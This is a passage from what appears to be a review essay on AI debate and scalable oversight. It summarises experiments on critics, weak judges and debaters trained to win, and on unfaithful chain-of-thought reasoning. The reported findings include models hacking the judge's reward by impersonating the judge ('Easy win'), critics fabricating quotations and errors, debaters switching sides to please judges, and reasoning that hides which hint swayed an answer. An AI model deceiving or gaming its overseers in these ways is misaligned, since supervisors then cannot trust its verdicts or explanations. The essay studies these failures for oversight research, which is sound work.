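| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% and 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% and 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% and 31% |
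| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% and 53% |

Debate helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic was no better, so the judge had nothing to gain by listening to it. The stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so this more obvious measure didn't predict where debate helped.

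The benefit also depended on whether the judge checked the criticism. Suppose a critic says that a program fails when the input is an empty list. The judge can check this by tracing what the program does with an empty list, or it can treat the claim as one opinion against the proposer's. The judges that benefited almost always checked. The other two did much less checking once a critic was present.

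Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers. A proposer's one-sided explanation made judges more inclined to agree with it, whether or not it was right, and the critic gave them a specific reason to disagree. A second independent adviser didn't have the critic's effect on the programming tasks. It cost about as much to run as a critic but added more advocacy instead of checking the proposer's answer.

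Rebuttals did not measurably help judges. Judges who saw only the proposer's answer and the critic's first statement did as well as judges who saw the full exchange, and in the pairings where debate worked, they reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. For a supervisor who only wants a correct label, the good method here that takes the least work is to ask for an answer, have a capable critic check it once, and show the judge both the answer and the critique.

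Five pairings is a small sample, and the two conditions for success always appeared together, so it's unclear whether a good critic would still help a judge that didn't check, or how much careful checking would help with a mediocre critic. The size of the gain also depends on wording, since simpler instructions to the judge cut the first pairing's gain from 14.0 points to 7.3. One concrete counterexample can settle the problems tested here, whereas a dispute about economic policy may need several rounds before anyone finds a claim the judge can check.

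This result supports criticism more than debate as a way to find the truth. The 2018 proposal relied on a long exchange that narrows a dispute until the judge can settle it. In this experiment, one well-informed objection helped the judge, and the rest of the exchange made no difference. Rebuttals might still be useful in training, or in disputes too complicated for one objection to resolve, but the experiment didn't test either.

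Even when the only goal is the right answer, the judge still has to test the critic's reasons, so reasons that others can check seem to help with accuracy as well as accountability. But removing the rebuttals, in which the proposer has to answer the critic, made no difference to the verdict. Rebuttals may still be worth having if someone later reads the transcript to find out why an answer was wrong. The researchers measured verdicts, so we can't tell from their results how much that reader would lose without the rebuttals.

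### Advisers who are allowed to agree

Debaters with fixed positions have to keep arguing even after they realise they are wrong. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, think this wastes what capable models could learn from each other. Their alternative borrows from human mediation. Two different models answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and tries to identify the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on, then either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. This continues until they agree or five turns have passed. A much weaker model then reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

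Jiang and colleagues used 620 disputes over graduate-level and expert multiple-choice questions. In each dispute, exactly one of the two advisers had started with the right answer. They compared the method with debate and with showing the judge arguments that the advisers wrote without seeing each other's work.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge answers alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
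| Separate arguments from both advisers | 57.0% |
| Advisers look for the crux and may concede | 62.1% |
| Always accepting the stronger adviser's first answer | 64.6% |

Debate led to lower accuracy than letting the advisers concede in ten of the 12 combinations of advisers, judge and question set. In every dispute, one of the two advisers was right, so a judge choosing at random would have scored 50%. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking as advisers, accuracy was 67.6% when they could concede and 46.3% when they debated. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the gap was much smaller. Accuracy was 56.5% with concession and 52.2% with debate, and separate arguments did better than either, at 59.3%.

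Agreement helps a weak judge because the advisers do the hardest part of the work. If 100 disputes are far beyond the judge's ability, the judge in a debate is guessing and gets about 50 right. If the advisers, who can follow each other's reasoning, instead settle 90 of the disputes themselves and get 60 of those right, the judge accepts all 90 answers, guesses on the last ten, and ends up with about 65 right. The result depends on how well the advisers know when to give way, and the judge's own ability hardly matters. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, stronger judges did about three points better with debate than with agreement.

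This seriously challenges the idea that supervisors need conflict. It also fits the results from the card puzzle and the bat-and-ball problem, where people gave up wrong answers when someone showed them a proof. An adviser who says "I was wrong about that step" gives the judge useful information that a debater with a fixed side has a strong incentive to withhold.

But the same mechanism makes a false agreement very hard to catch, whereas a judge in a debate can at least see that somebody disagrees. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of disputes, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. It almost never objected when both advisers settled on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap".

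Agreement may also reflect how readily a model changes its answer. GPT-4o adopted the other adviser's answer in about 86% of its recorded moves, replacing a wrong answer with a right one in 50% of moves and a right answer with a wrong one in 36%. Carro and colleagues found a similar problem when panels of AI judges discussed a debate. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion without that requirement raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models. Jiang and colleagues' advisers were also different models, and two copies of the same model might have agreed on wrong answers more often.

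The largest reservation is that Jiang and colleagues assume the advisers broadly follow their instructions and reason in good faith. They say that debate and their own method are similarly vulnerable if an adviser is fundamentally dishonest, but they didn't test this, and there are reasons to doubt it. In a debate, the opponent gains by exposing a lie. When both advisers may concede, a dishonest one can persuade a partner that gives way easily to accept a false answer, and then nobody is left to challenge it. Two dishonest advisers with a common interest could also agree on the answer that suits them.

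The method therefore suits a supervisor who trusts the advisers' intentions but worries about their mistakes. Irving and colleagues designed debate for a supervisor who can't assume good intentions, so a test with honest advisers measures debate's drawbacks but little of the protection it might provide. A fairer comparison would give one adviser a reason to deceive. The supervisor could also keep some of the benefit of both methods by letting the advisers settle what they can, then asking a critic that took no part in the discussion to attack their agreed answer.

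## Whether training debaters to win keeps the judge accurate

Most of the AI debate experiments so far used existing models without further training. Irving and colleagues proposed a more demanding setup, in which a model debates repeatedly and training reinforces whatever wins.

Debaters trained to win are harder to judge than untrained ones. Suppose a judge catches nine wrong solutions in ten, but accepts almost any solution that contains the phrase "standard textbook result". If only two solutions in a hundred contain the phrase before training, this weakness barely affects the judge's accuracy. But a model trained on the judge's verdicts may learn that the phrase gets solutions accepted, and then nearly all its solutions will contain it. The judge hasn't changed, but most of the solutions it now sees are ones it gets wrong.

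Judge hacking means winning by exploiting the judge's recurring mistakes instead of by being right. In a post about their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues suggest that a model trained strongly against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will learn to exploit the judge's flaws unless something in the training prevents it. They hope a debate opponent can prevent it, because the opponent gains by pointing out the trick. But the opponent trains against the same judge and can learn tricks of its own.

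### An early success with short stories

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first clear gain in judge accuracy from training debaters. An attempt in 2023 had not made judges significantly more accurate. They trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to debate questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained to imitate human verdicts.

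The model debated copies of itself, each assigned a side. At each turn it wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers played out the debate from both. They then trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in its side. On 433 questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the model they started from. Similar training raised a lone adviser's success rate at convincing the judge from 36% to about 50%, but the judge became no more accurate.

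By the end of training, the debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than at the start. The adviser seemed to quote less, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. When the researchers tried a different judge, GPT-4o, the versions of the debater that had done well with the original judge also did well with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation was much lower for the adviser (0.51), which suggests that it had partly learned the quirks of the original judge.

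The extra quotations also help with accountability, because a reader can look them up. They were especially valuable in this test because the debaters could see the source text and the judge could not. But the debaters' replies to each other added little. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate, and 75% of the time after reading two one-sided cases by advisers who hadn't seen each other's work. Its verdicts were as accurate after one speech per side as after two. The main benefit of an opponent may have been to discourage empty speeches during training.

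### A proposer, a critic and a weaker judge

The 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues gave the judge everything except the debaters' ability. Each round of training went as follows:

1. The proposer reads a mathematics problem of the kind set in competitions for strong school students. It reasons in private, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private, and writes a short critique.
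3. The judge reads all of this and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct, and the votes set both rewards.
4. Training makes the model more likely to write the kinds of solutions and critiques that earned high rewards.

One model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both proposer and critic. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers never trained. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The debating model initially solved slightly fewer but soon overtook the judge.

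The researchers had the true answers but kept them out of the debate training, because supervisors with an answer key wouldn't need a judge. They used the answers to measure accuracy and to train another copy of the model directly on whether its answers were right, which gave a rough upper limit. As a baseline, they trained a proposer on the judge's verdicts without a critic.

| What set the reward | Peak accuracy on problems held back from training |
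|---|---|
| The judge, after reading only the solution | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the baseline and the ceiling, or about 45%. Kenton and colleagues call this a small effect in absolute terms. They put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent evidence.

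The results after the peak matter more. The researchers tracked how closely the judge's verdicts correlated with the truth. Accuracy alone would have been misleading, because if 75 of 100 solutions are right, a judge who approves all of them scores 75% without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Without a critic, the correlation fell steadily, and the proposer's reward kept rising while its answers got worse. With a critic, the correlation stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

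A developer without an answer key sees only the reward. In the one-sided version, that developer would see the reward rise steadily and keep training well after the answers started getting worse. With debate, training for too long does much less harm, so the developer doesn't have to guess when to stop.

The one-sided proposer was winning by writing comments into its solutions in the voice of the judge, or of a critic who wasn't there. It did this in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on top of a secretary's pile, one at a time during the day, and the eighth has been typed by lunch. The problem asks in how many orders the secretary might type the letters left after lunch. The proposer answered 128 because it assumed that the ninth letter arrived after lunch and was the next one typed. But the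 secretary could have typed it in the morning, or it could have arrived after some of the older letters were done, and the correct answer is 704. The proposer also wrote in its solution that "Bob can't find flaws" and predicted an "Easy win", and the judge accepted the solution.

The judge's written responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic present, the proposer stopped impersonating people, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The judge kept working through the mathematics.

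### Rebuttals and a weaker judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the proposer's rebuttal made no measurable difference to verdicts, but that experiment involved no training. Kenton and colleagues also found no advantage from a rebuttal when they used their ordinary judge. They then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems alone.

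With this weaker judge, a critique helped and a rebuttal helped further, bringing the proposer's accuracy close to what it had reached with the stronger judge and a critique alone. So a second round can partly make up for a judge who can't do the task, the situation Irving and colleagues designed debate for.

The debate transcripts were much less encouraging than the accuracy scores. Critics facing the weakened judge invented quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. Proposers used capital letters and accusations in their rebuttals, but the judge still focused more on the mathematics than it had without the rebuttal.

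### What the reward pays for

The judge rules only on the final answer, so a critic who truthfully exposes a bad step should lose if the answer is still right. A critic who invents an error wins if the judge believes it. Training therefore rewards effective critiques, whether or not they are true.

Kenton and colleagues instructed some critics to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. Early in training these critics often conceded, but by late in training they rarely did, and they behaved just like critics instructed to attack. Some pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped. Others complained about the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real, which sometimes won them a vote or two.

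The same pressure can also favour honesty. When the researchers told the proposer to give a convincing wrong answer, training overrode that instruction too, and the model went back to solving the problems. They call this a mild test because a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to correct than one that has only been told to.

Kenton and colleagues don't regard a lying critic as a failure of the protocol. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case available whatever the facts, and after training they keep only the proposer's first answer. This makes sense if the purpose of debate is to produce a good proposer, but it means that nobody holds the critic accountable for what it said.

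Ruling on the final answer also makes the judge's job harder. Debate was supposed to let a weak judge settle a dispute by checking one narrow step. In this experiment, a judge who confirms that a step is wrong still doesn't know whether the answer is wrong, and may have to solve the problem independently. If solutions with unsound reasoning lost, the task would suit a weak judge better and the proposer would be accountable for its argument. But this rule would also reject some correct answers, and researchers would need a way to grade the reasoning as well as the answers.

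The debaters' private reasoning also escapes the reward, which covers only the case that each one chooses to present.

### The cost of keeping critics brief

The results so far come from critics limited to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe whoever wrote more. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed, because a correct answer no longer helped it win.

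The critic has a built-in advantage because it writes after seeing the solution, while the proposer must prepare for any possible attack. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless the rules restrict the players. Even when limited to 150 words, critics used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate.

The limit kept the judge accurate but also restricted what critics could explain. A short critique is enough when the error is easy to state. In one debate, the proposer calculated the minimum of an expression using a value that no three positive numbers could produce, and the critic showed this within its 100 words. In the bridge hearing, a critic could easily state that the quarry's lorries weigh 36 tonnes, but might not have room to explain how the steel weakens over twenty winters. An inspector who read the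 transcript later would then find that objection either stated without support or missing.

Here the two aims of debate conflict, because the rule that protects the verdict leaves later readers with less to check. However, the researchers observed judge hacking only in preliminary runs, for which they published no figures, and they describe the loss of explanation without measuring it. Brevity can also help accountability, since readers may miss the one checkable claim in a long critique. But it can also make arguments less clear, as in the 2019 debates, where the 250-character limit let debaters exploit ambiguities.

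In another test that supports the same conclusion, Kenton and colleagues asked a proposer without a critic to set out its solution in short numbered steps, which should make the reasoning easier to check. Its accuracy peaked lower than the baseline's and then fell faster. They suspect the formatting took effort away from the mathematics.

Developers could ask the critic for a second, longer explanation that the judge never sees, and save it for later readers. This would keep the explanation's length from swaying the judge. But if the reward doesn't depend on the longer explanation, training won't push the critic to make it accurate.

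### Better answers from a misled judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of a similar experiment that Wells and colleagues ran at about the same time. In both, a proposer and a critic argued about mathematics before a weaker AI judge. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the proposer's answers became more accurate over training, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

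The proposer's answers can improve even as the judge's verdicts get worse. Suppose the critic is so persuasive that the judge accepts only 40 of every 100 right solutions and 10 of every 100 wrong ones. The verdicts are poor because most right solutions lose. But the proposer still wins four times as often when it is right, so training can strengthen whatever leads it to right solutions. Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when they told a critic to mislead the weakened judge. The critic fabricated arithmetic errors throughout training and the judge's verdicts got worse, yet the proposer improved about as much as it did against an ordinary critic.

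A developer who wants only the proposer's answers might accept this, but it is unacceptable for anyone who relies on the verdicts or reads the critiques to learn what was wrong with an answer.

Kenton and colleagues think the difference between the two experiments comes partly from the task. The model in Wells and colleagues' experiment could already solve and judge most of its problems before training, and Kenton's team believes this led Wells's team to weaken it by cutting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or word fragments. Kenton's team used harder problems and more capable models, and retrained the whole model. With so many differences, it is hard to say which mattered. The rules may matter as much as the models, since the critics in Kenton's experiment also hacked the judge before the team imposed word limits.

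It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, tested this by selecting from many samples, which takes less compute than training. For each of 28 problems in coding, formal proof and grid puzzles, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. The group then selected the solutions and critiques that did best with the judge. On the coding problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy when there was no critic, and adding a critic prevented this. Also selecting the most damaging critiques made no significant difference.

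Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in preliminary runs, where a critic that didn't train alongside the proposer worked no better than having no critic. One possible reason is that Arcadia Alignment's method treats every problem separately, so unlike real training, it can't discover a trick that works on all of them. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics. A critic that never changes may be unable to counter a proposer that has found such a trick.

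A critic that can identify the right answer doesn't necessarily win, either. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the true answers, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it was slow to learn how to convince the judge. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to persuade. Either problem would limit what debate can achieve, however good the critic is.

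### When people are wrong in regular ways

The judges in these training experiments were AI models, but human judges have predictable weaknesses too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that changing how one side presented its case shifted human verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points. Debaters trained to win could learn to exploit a weakness like this consistently.

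UK AISI has proposed a way to limit the damage without first finding out where people go wrong. It assumes that people are wrong about no more than a small share of questions. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, may overrule human answers up to that share. He commits to a rule that picks out the questions on which he distrusts people, and whenever the debate reaches one, he can replace the human answer with whatever he likes.

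Suppose the share is 1% of 10,000 equally likely questions, so Bob can overrule 100 answers. Alice loses if her conclusion depends on one human answer, because Bob can reverse it. If 3,000 answers support her and she needs only 2,000, reversing 100 doesn't hurt her. Bob can attack any answer without knowing which ones are mistaken, so Alice wins only if her argument would survive 100 mistakes anywhere. As with the stability conditions in the newer debate protocols, an honest Alice will lose if her case depends on a few crucial answers.

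Bob's rule could be far too long to write down. UK AISI suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it afresh, for each question, whether to distrust that question. Supervisors could try the copy on a sample of questions to check that it doesn't object too often. This resembles the cross-examination in Barnes and colleagues' rules, and it requires the copy to have worked out a great deal before the debate begins. The guarantee also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and UK AISI isn't sure how much of it would hold for realistic debaters.

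A more basic problem is that the 1% depends on which questions are counted. People may be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally face and about most of the strange questions that trained debaters steer them towards. The proposal works only if supervisors measure the error rate on the right set of questions.

A reader of the proposal asked how anyone could check the error rate on questions with no answer key. One suggestion was that supervisors could sometimes get better answers from larger, more expert teams with more time, and compare them with the usual answers. The other was to raise Bob's allowance until debate stops producing useful work, then lower it a little. Its proposer conceded that this "isn't amazing", since it sets the allowance by how much protection developers can get while keeping debate useful, rather than by how often people are wrong.

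## Whether having to give reasons makes them honest and checkable

Having to explain yourself can change what you say without changing how you think. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers made this distinction in a 2011 National Academies chapter on holding intelligence analysts accountable. An analyst who expects questions may adjust her public position to suit the questioner. She may also examine her reasoning more critically in private, or just get better at justifying it.

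### When expecting questions makes people think harder

Psychologists have run many experiments in which some participants expect to explain their judgments and others don't. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed this research and found that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment, and that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms" make people more self-critical.

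One of the conditions is that people know, before they make up their minds, that they will have to explain themselves. Someone who finds out afterwards already has a position and tends to put the extra effort into defending it.

It also matters whether people know what their audience thinks. If they do, the easiest course is to agree with the audience, which Tetlock calls the acceptability heuristic. If they don't, they have to prepare for objections from any side, so they look harder at evidence against their own view. Suppose an engineer learns, before opening a traffic survey for a proposed bridge, that a panel of strangers will question her. She has good reason to read the whole survey, but less reason to read the parts that might count against the bridge if she knows the panel's chairman wants it built.

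The other condition is whether the audience judges how people reached a decision (process accountability) or how it turned out (outcome accountability). Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, report that the experiments mostly favour process accountability. People who had to explain their methods searched for information more thoroughly, gave better-calibrated probabilities and were less likely to keep spending on a failing project. One suggested reason is that people worry less when a sound method will protect them from blame for bad luck.

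However, the advantage depends on the task. In a 2011 experiment that Patil and colleagues describe, outcome accountability made people worse at simple analytical tasks but better at tasks that required taking in many features as a whole.

Patil and colleagues also doubt how well the laboratory results apply elsewhere. Experimenters usually didn't tell participants what counted as a good method, so participants had to find one that almost anyone would accept. Most organisations have approved procedures, and an employee can avoid criticism by following them, even when they are bad. Experimenters may also have produced some of the benefit by treating the process groups with more respect. They typically offered those groups an interview about their thinking, while some outcome groups got only a bonus for accuracy.

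In *Do the Right Thing* (1999), staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. The paper reports that accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, and not always the most accurate information.

AI debate with assigned sides meets these conditions poorly. The debater has a position to defend before it sees the evidence, and if it has trained against the same judge for thousands of rounds, it has had ample opportunity to learn which arguments that judge favors. Models may not respond to accountability as people do, but rewarding them for pleasing a familiar judge encourages them to say what the judge will accept, much as the acceptability heuristic leads people to do.

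### The Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts

Experiments like these usually last about an hour, and little depends on them. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States, accidentally provided a test with much higher stakes. Its staff had taped meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, while under pressure from Congress, members learned that typed transcripts still existed. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them after five years, and members could expect their future remarks to be published on the same schedule.

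The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had told Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, tested this prediction by following the 19 people who were on the committee when the news came out, using meetings from four years before to four years after.

Members asked 29% fewer questions in the policy discussion after 1993, but that drop alone doesn't show the effect of publication. The economy had changed too, and staff had begun to edit the transcripts lightly, which might have removed short interjections. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared members with each other. Newcomers to the Federal Reserve still had reputations to make, so publication should have affected them more than it affected veterans. Suppose that newcomers went from using eight numbers a meeting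 to 14, and veterans from eight to ten. Hansen and colleagues would attribute two of the newcomers' six extra numbers to whatever affected everyone, and the other four to publication.

Each meeting had two main parts. Members first gave reports on the economy that they had spent weeks preparing. Then Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded. The table shows how newcomers changed relative to colleagues with 20 more years of experience, as a percentage of the average before 1993.

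| | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned | +48% | +78% |
| Separate statements | No clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −52% |

Newcomers also raised a wider range of subjects than before when they reported on the economy, and a narrower range when they discussed policy. Hansen and colleagues conclude that publication made them prepare better and conform more. This fits the laboratory findings, because newcomers conformed in the part of the meeting where they already knew the chairman's view.

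The evidence for better preparation is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers repeated the analysis as though the change had come in October 1990, when there was no change. They found a 47.5% increase in newcomers' use of numbers about the economy, almost the same as the increase after the real change. It wasn't statistically significant, and they put it down to noise. In the policy discussion, the analysis with the false date showed a fall, so the rise after the real change is more convincing there. A member can also quote more figures without understanding the economy any better.

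The evidence for conformity is mixed as well. Newcomers clearly asked fewer questions, but the estimated probability that they would go along with Greenspan rose by only 3.5% relative to its earlier average. The researchers also found no significant difference between newcomers and veterans in an earlier study's direct record of who voiced dissent.

Hansen and colleagues weighed the two effects by measuring how well the subjects each member raised predicted what others would talk about later. Newcomers became more influential by this measure, including over Greenspan. The researchers infer that newcomers' remarks had become more informative overall, but they add that this doesn't show that interest-rate decisions improved.

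Publication had a mixed effect on accountability because it gave later readers more figures to check but reduced the questioning that might have exposed a bad figure at the time. Debate offers some protection against this because an opponent is there to attack and loses by staying quiet.

The researchers suggest copying the Bank of England, whose rate-setters argue freely on one day and read out prepared statements on the next. The Bank publishes transcripts of only the second day. This protects the discussion and still gives the public a reasoned case to examine. But the transcripts leave out the discussion that may have persuaded each member.

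### Facts without the step that connects them

Reasons given in public can be hard to check even when they are full of facts. In *Reason-Giving In Deliberative Forums*, Adams (2014) analysed eight two-hour meetings at which ordinary Americans discussed immigration, energy or health care. Speakers usually supported their conclusions with evidence, but they often didn't explain why the evidence supported them.

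Adams gives the example of a speaker who says that transport is a major source of greenhouse gases, so the government should promote cleaner vehicles. The speaker assumes that a government programme would cut emissions. Someone could accept the fact about transport but reject that assumption, perhaps because they expect markets to do better. Adams points out that people who think alike can fill in an unstated assumption for themselves, while people who disagree need it spelled out.

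An opponent can demand a missing step in an argument, and the rules that Barnes and colleagues tried in 2019 would have made the speaker concede the objection or answer it. So debate probably does more than publication alone to make an argument complete enough to check, but that argument may not be the one the speaker relied on.

### Models that take the judge's side

Before the 2026 experiment on human and AI judges, the same team studied whether AI debaters argue for what they believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used moral dilemmas and contentious questions with no agreed answer. The team asked four models each question five times, then asked again in different words. They counted a model's usual answer as its prior belief and dropped every question where rewording changed any model's answer, which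 left 145 of 300.

The researchers then told a model about the judge it would have to persuade, and let it choose a side. They described each judge as someone likely to disagree with the model's earlier answer. In one case, the model had put doing one's duty ahead of retribution, and the judge was a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. The models often abandoned their earlier answer for the side the judge seemed likely to prefer. They rarely switched when they were told nothing about the judge.

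Having an opponent didn't reliably make the models switch less often. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often when they would be arguing alone, but GPT-4o and o3 switched more often when they would face another debater.

The actual judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, instructed to be objective rather than play the character. All four debaters were more persuasive when they argued for their own prior answer. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

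Debaters may instead have won more often when arguing for their own views because the judge already shared them. The judge chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing, and the researchers think its prior beliefs had a lot to do with that. If the debaters and the judge tended to share opinions, which is likely on the easier moral questions, a debater arguing for its own view was often also arguing for the judge's. It would then win more often even if sincerity added nothing to its arguments.

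The researchers also gave GPT-5 pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's own view and one against it, without saying which was which. GPT-5 generally rated the argument against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence and attack the opponent more. Carro and colleagues mention research showing that lying takes people more effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, but they don't know whether anything similar happens in a model.

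If these ratings are a fair guide, anyone who assumed that the clearer of two arguments was the sincere one would be wrong more often than right. A fluent public reason is therefore weak evidence about why a model holds a view, since the same model can write an equally fluent one for the opposite view. However, the researchers describe their measure of belief as relatively weak, and a model may give the same answer five times without having anything much like a human conviction.

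### Training a model to be easy to check

Supervisors could try to train models for clarity directly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI made an early attempt in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using school mathematics problems. They found that rewarding a model only for correct answers could make its solutions harder for people to follow.

Researchers trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that it accepted. They repeated this over several rounds to expose the verifier to new kinds of misleading solutions. As training went on, people who had little time to check the work became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's.

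The helpful prover wrote more clearly but solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the answer right. The researchers call this loss a legibility tax. Kenton and colleagues saw a similar loss in 2026 when they asked a proposer for short numbered steps. A supervisor might reasonably accept some loss of accuracy to get solutions that people can check, particularly where one undetected error would have serious consequences. But this training rewards solutions that a weaker reader can verify, and a model could meet that standard with a clean proof it wrote after finding the answer some other way.

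### Comparing the explanation with what changed the answer

One way to test whether a model's explanation is genuine is to add something to the prompt that influences its answer and see whether it appears in the explanation. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They tested models that write out their reasoning before answering, asking each multiple-choice question once on its own and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.

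If a model answered C without the hint and A with it, the hint had very probably changed its answer. The researchers read the model's reasoning to see whether it mentioned using the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Otherwise, the model typically argued for A without mentioning the professor.

The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded them for following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Training models to get answers right made their explanations more candid at first, but the improvement soon levelled off.

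These are older models, and the test makes concealment easier because a model can follow a hint without writing anything down. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the hidden task hard enough that models had to work through it in writing, and the models then revealed what they were doing. Written reasoning seems to be much better evidence of what a model is doing when the model can't do the task without it.

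A model that reasons in private first can settle on an answer or a tactic there and write its public case afterwards, so it rarely needs the debate speech to work out either one. If models leave out what influenced them even in their working notes, supervisors have little reason to expect more candour in a speech written to win.

### What a supervisor needs to know

A reason can be public, correct, and the speaker's real basis for the conclusion. The example of the engineer who opposes the bridge shows that a reason can have some of these properties without the others.

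| The engineer's objection | Public | Correct | His real ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| He cites the quarry's 36-tonne lorries, which are why he objects. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| He cites the lorries, but he objects because a rival builder is paying him. | Yes | Yes | No |
| He misreads the survey and honestly objects to 63-tonne lorries. | Yes | No | Yes |
| He objects because of the lorries, but says only that he has a bad feeling. | No | Yes | Yes |

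If the judge can read the survey, oversight requires only that reasons be public and correct. The engineer's objection still counts even though the engineer was paid, and an honest misreading still has to be corrected. Supervisors who also required sincerity would reject good objections.

If nobody can check the claim, the judge has to rely on the engineer's judgment, so it matters what that judgment rests on. Suppose he has advised on 100 bridges, and inspectors have checked 20 of his reports and found them all correct. This is good evidence about the other 80 if the same considerations decided all 100, but poor evidence if he is careful only where he expects an inspection and otherwise writes whatever his client wants. His stated reasons could look equally good in both kinds of report.

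The same problem arises when supervisors test a model on questions they can answer and then rely on it for questions they can't. Accurate reasons on the test questions show that the model can produce them, but it may still decide its answers on other grounds once nobody can catch a mistake.

Unlike the engineer's employers, supervisors can ask a model the same question again with one fact changed. They could say, for example, that the lorries weigh 26 tonnes, which the bridge could carry. If the model objected to the design because of the lorries, it should now withdraw the objection. If it gives another reason for the same verdict, the verdict probably had some other basis all along. But Chen and colleagues knew which hint to look for because they had planted it. A supervisor who doesn't suspect the rival builder won't think to remove him from the question, and the opponent in a debate can't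 point him out without evidence that he exists.

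## How an oversight experiment could measure both effects

In *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues point out that few collections of debates include the arguments, the evidence behind them and the judge's reasons together. This makes it hard to tell why a judge went wrong. An experiment that kept all three could measure the truth effect and the accountability effect on the same debates, using methods that researchers have mostly tried separately.

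### Questions and planted errors

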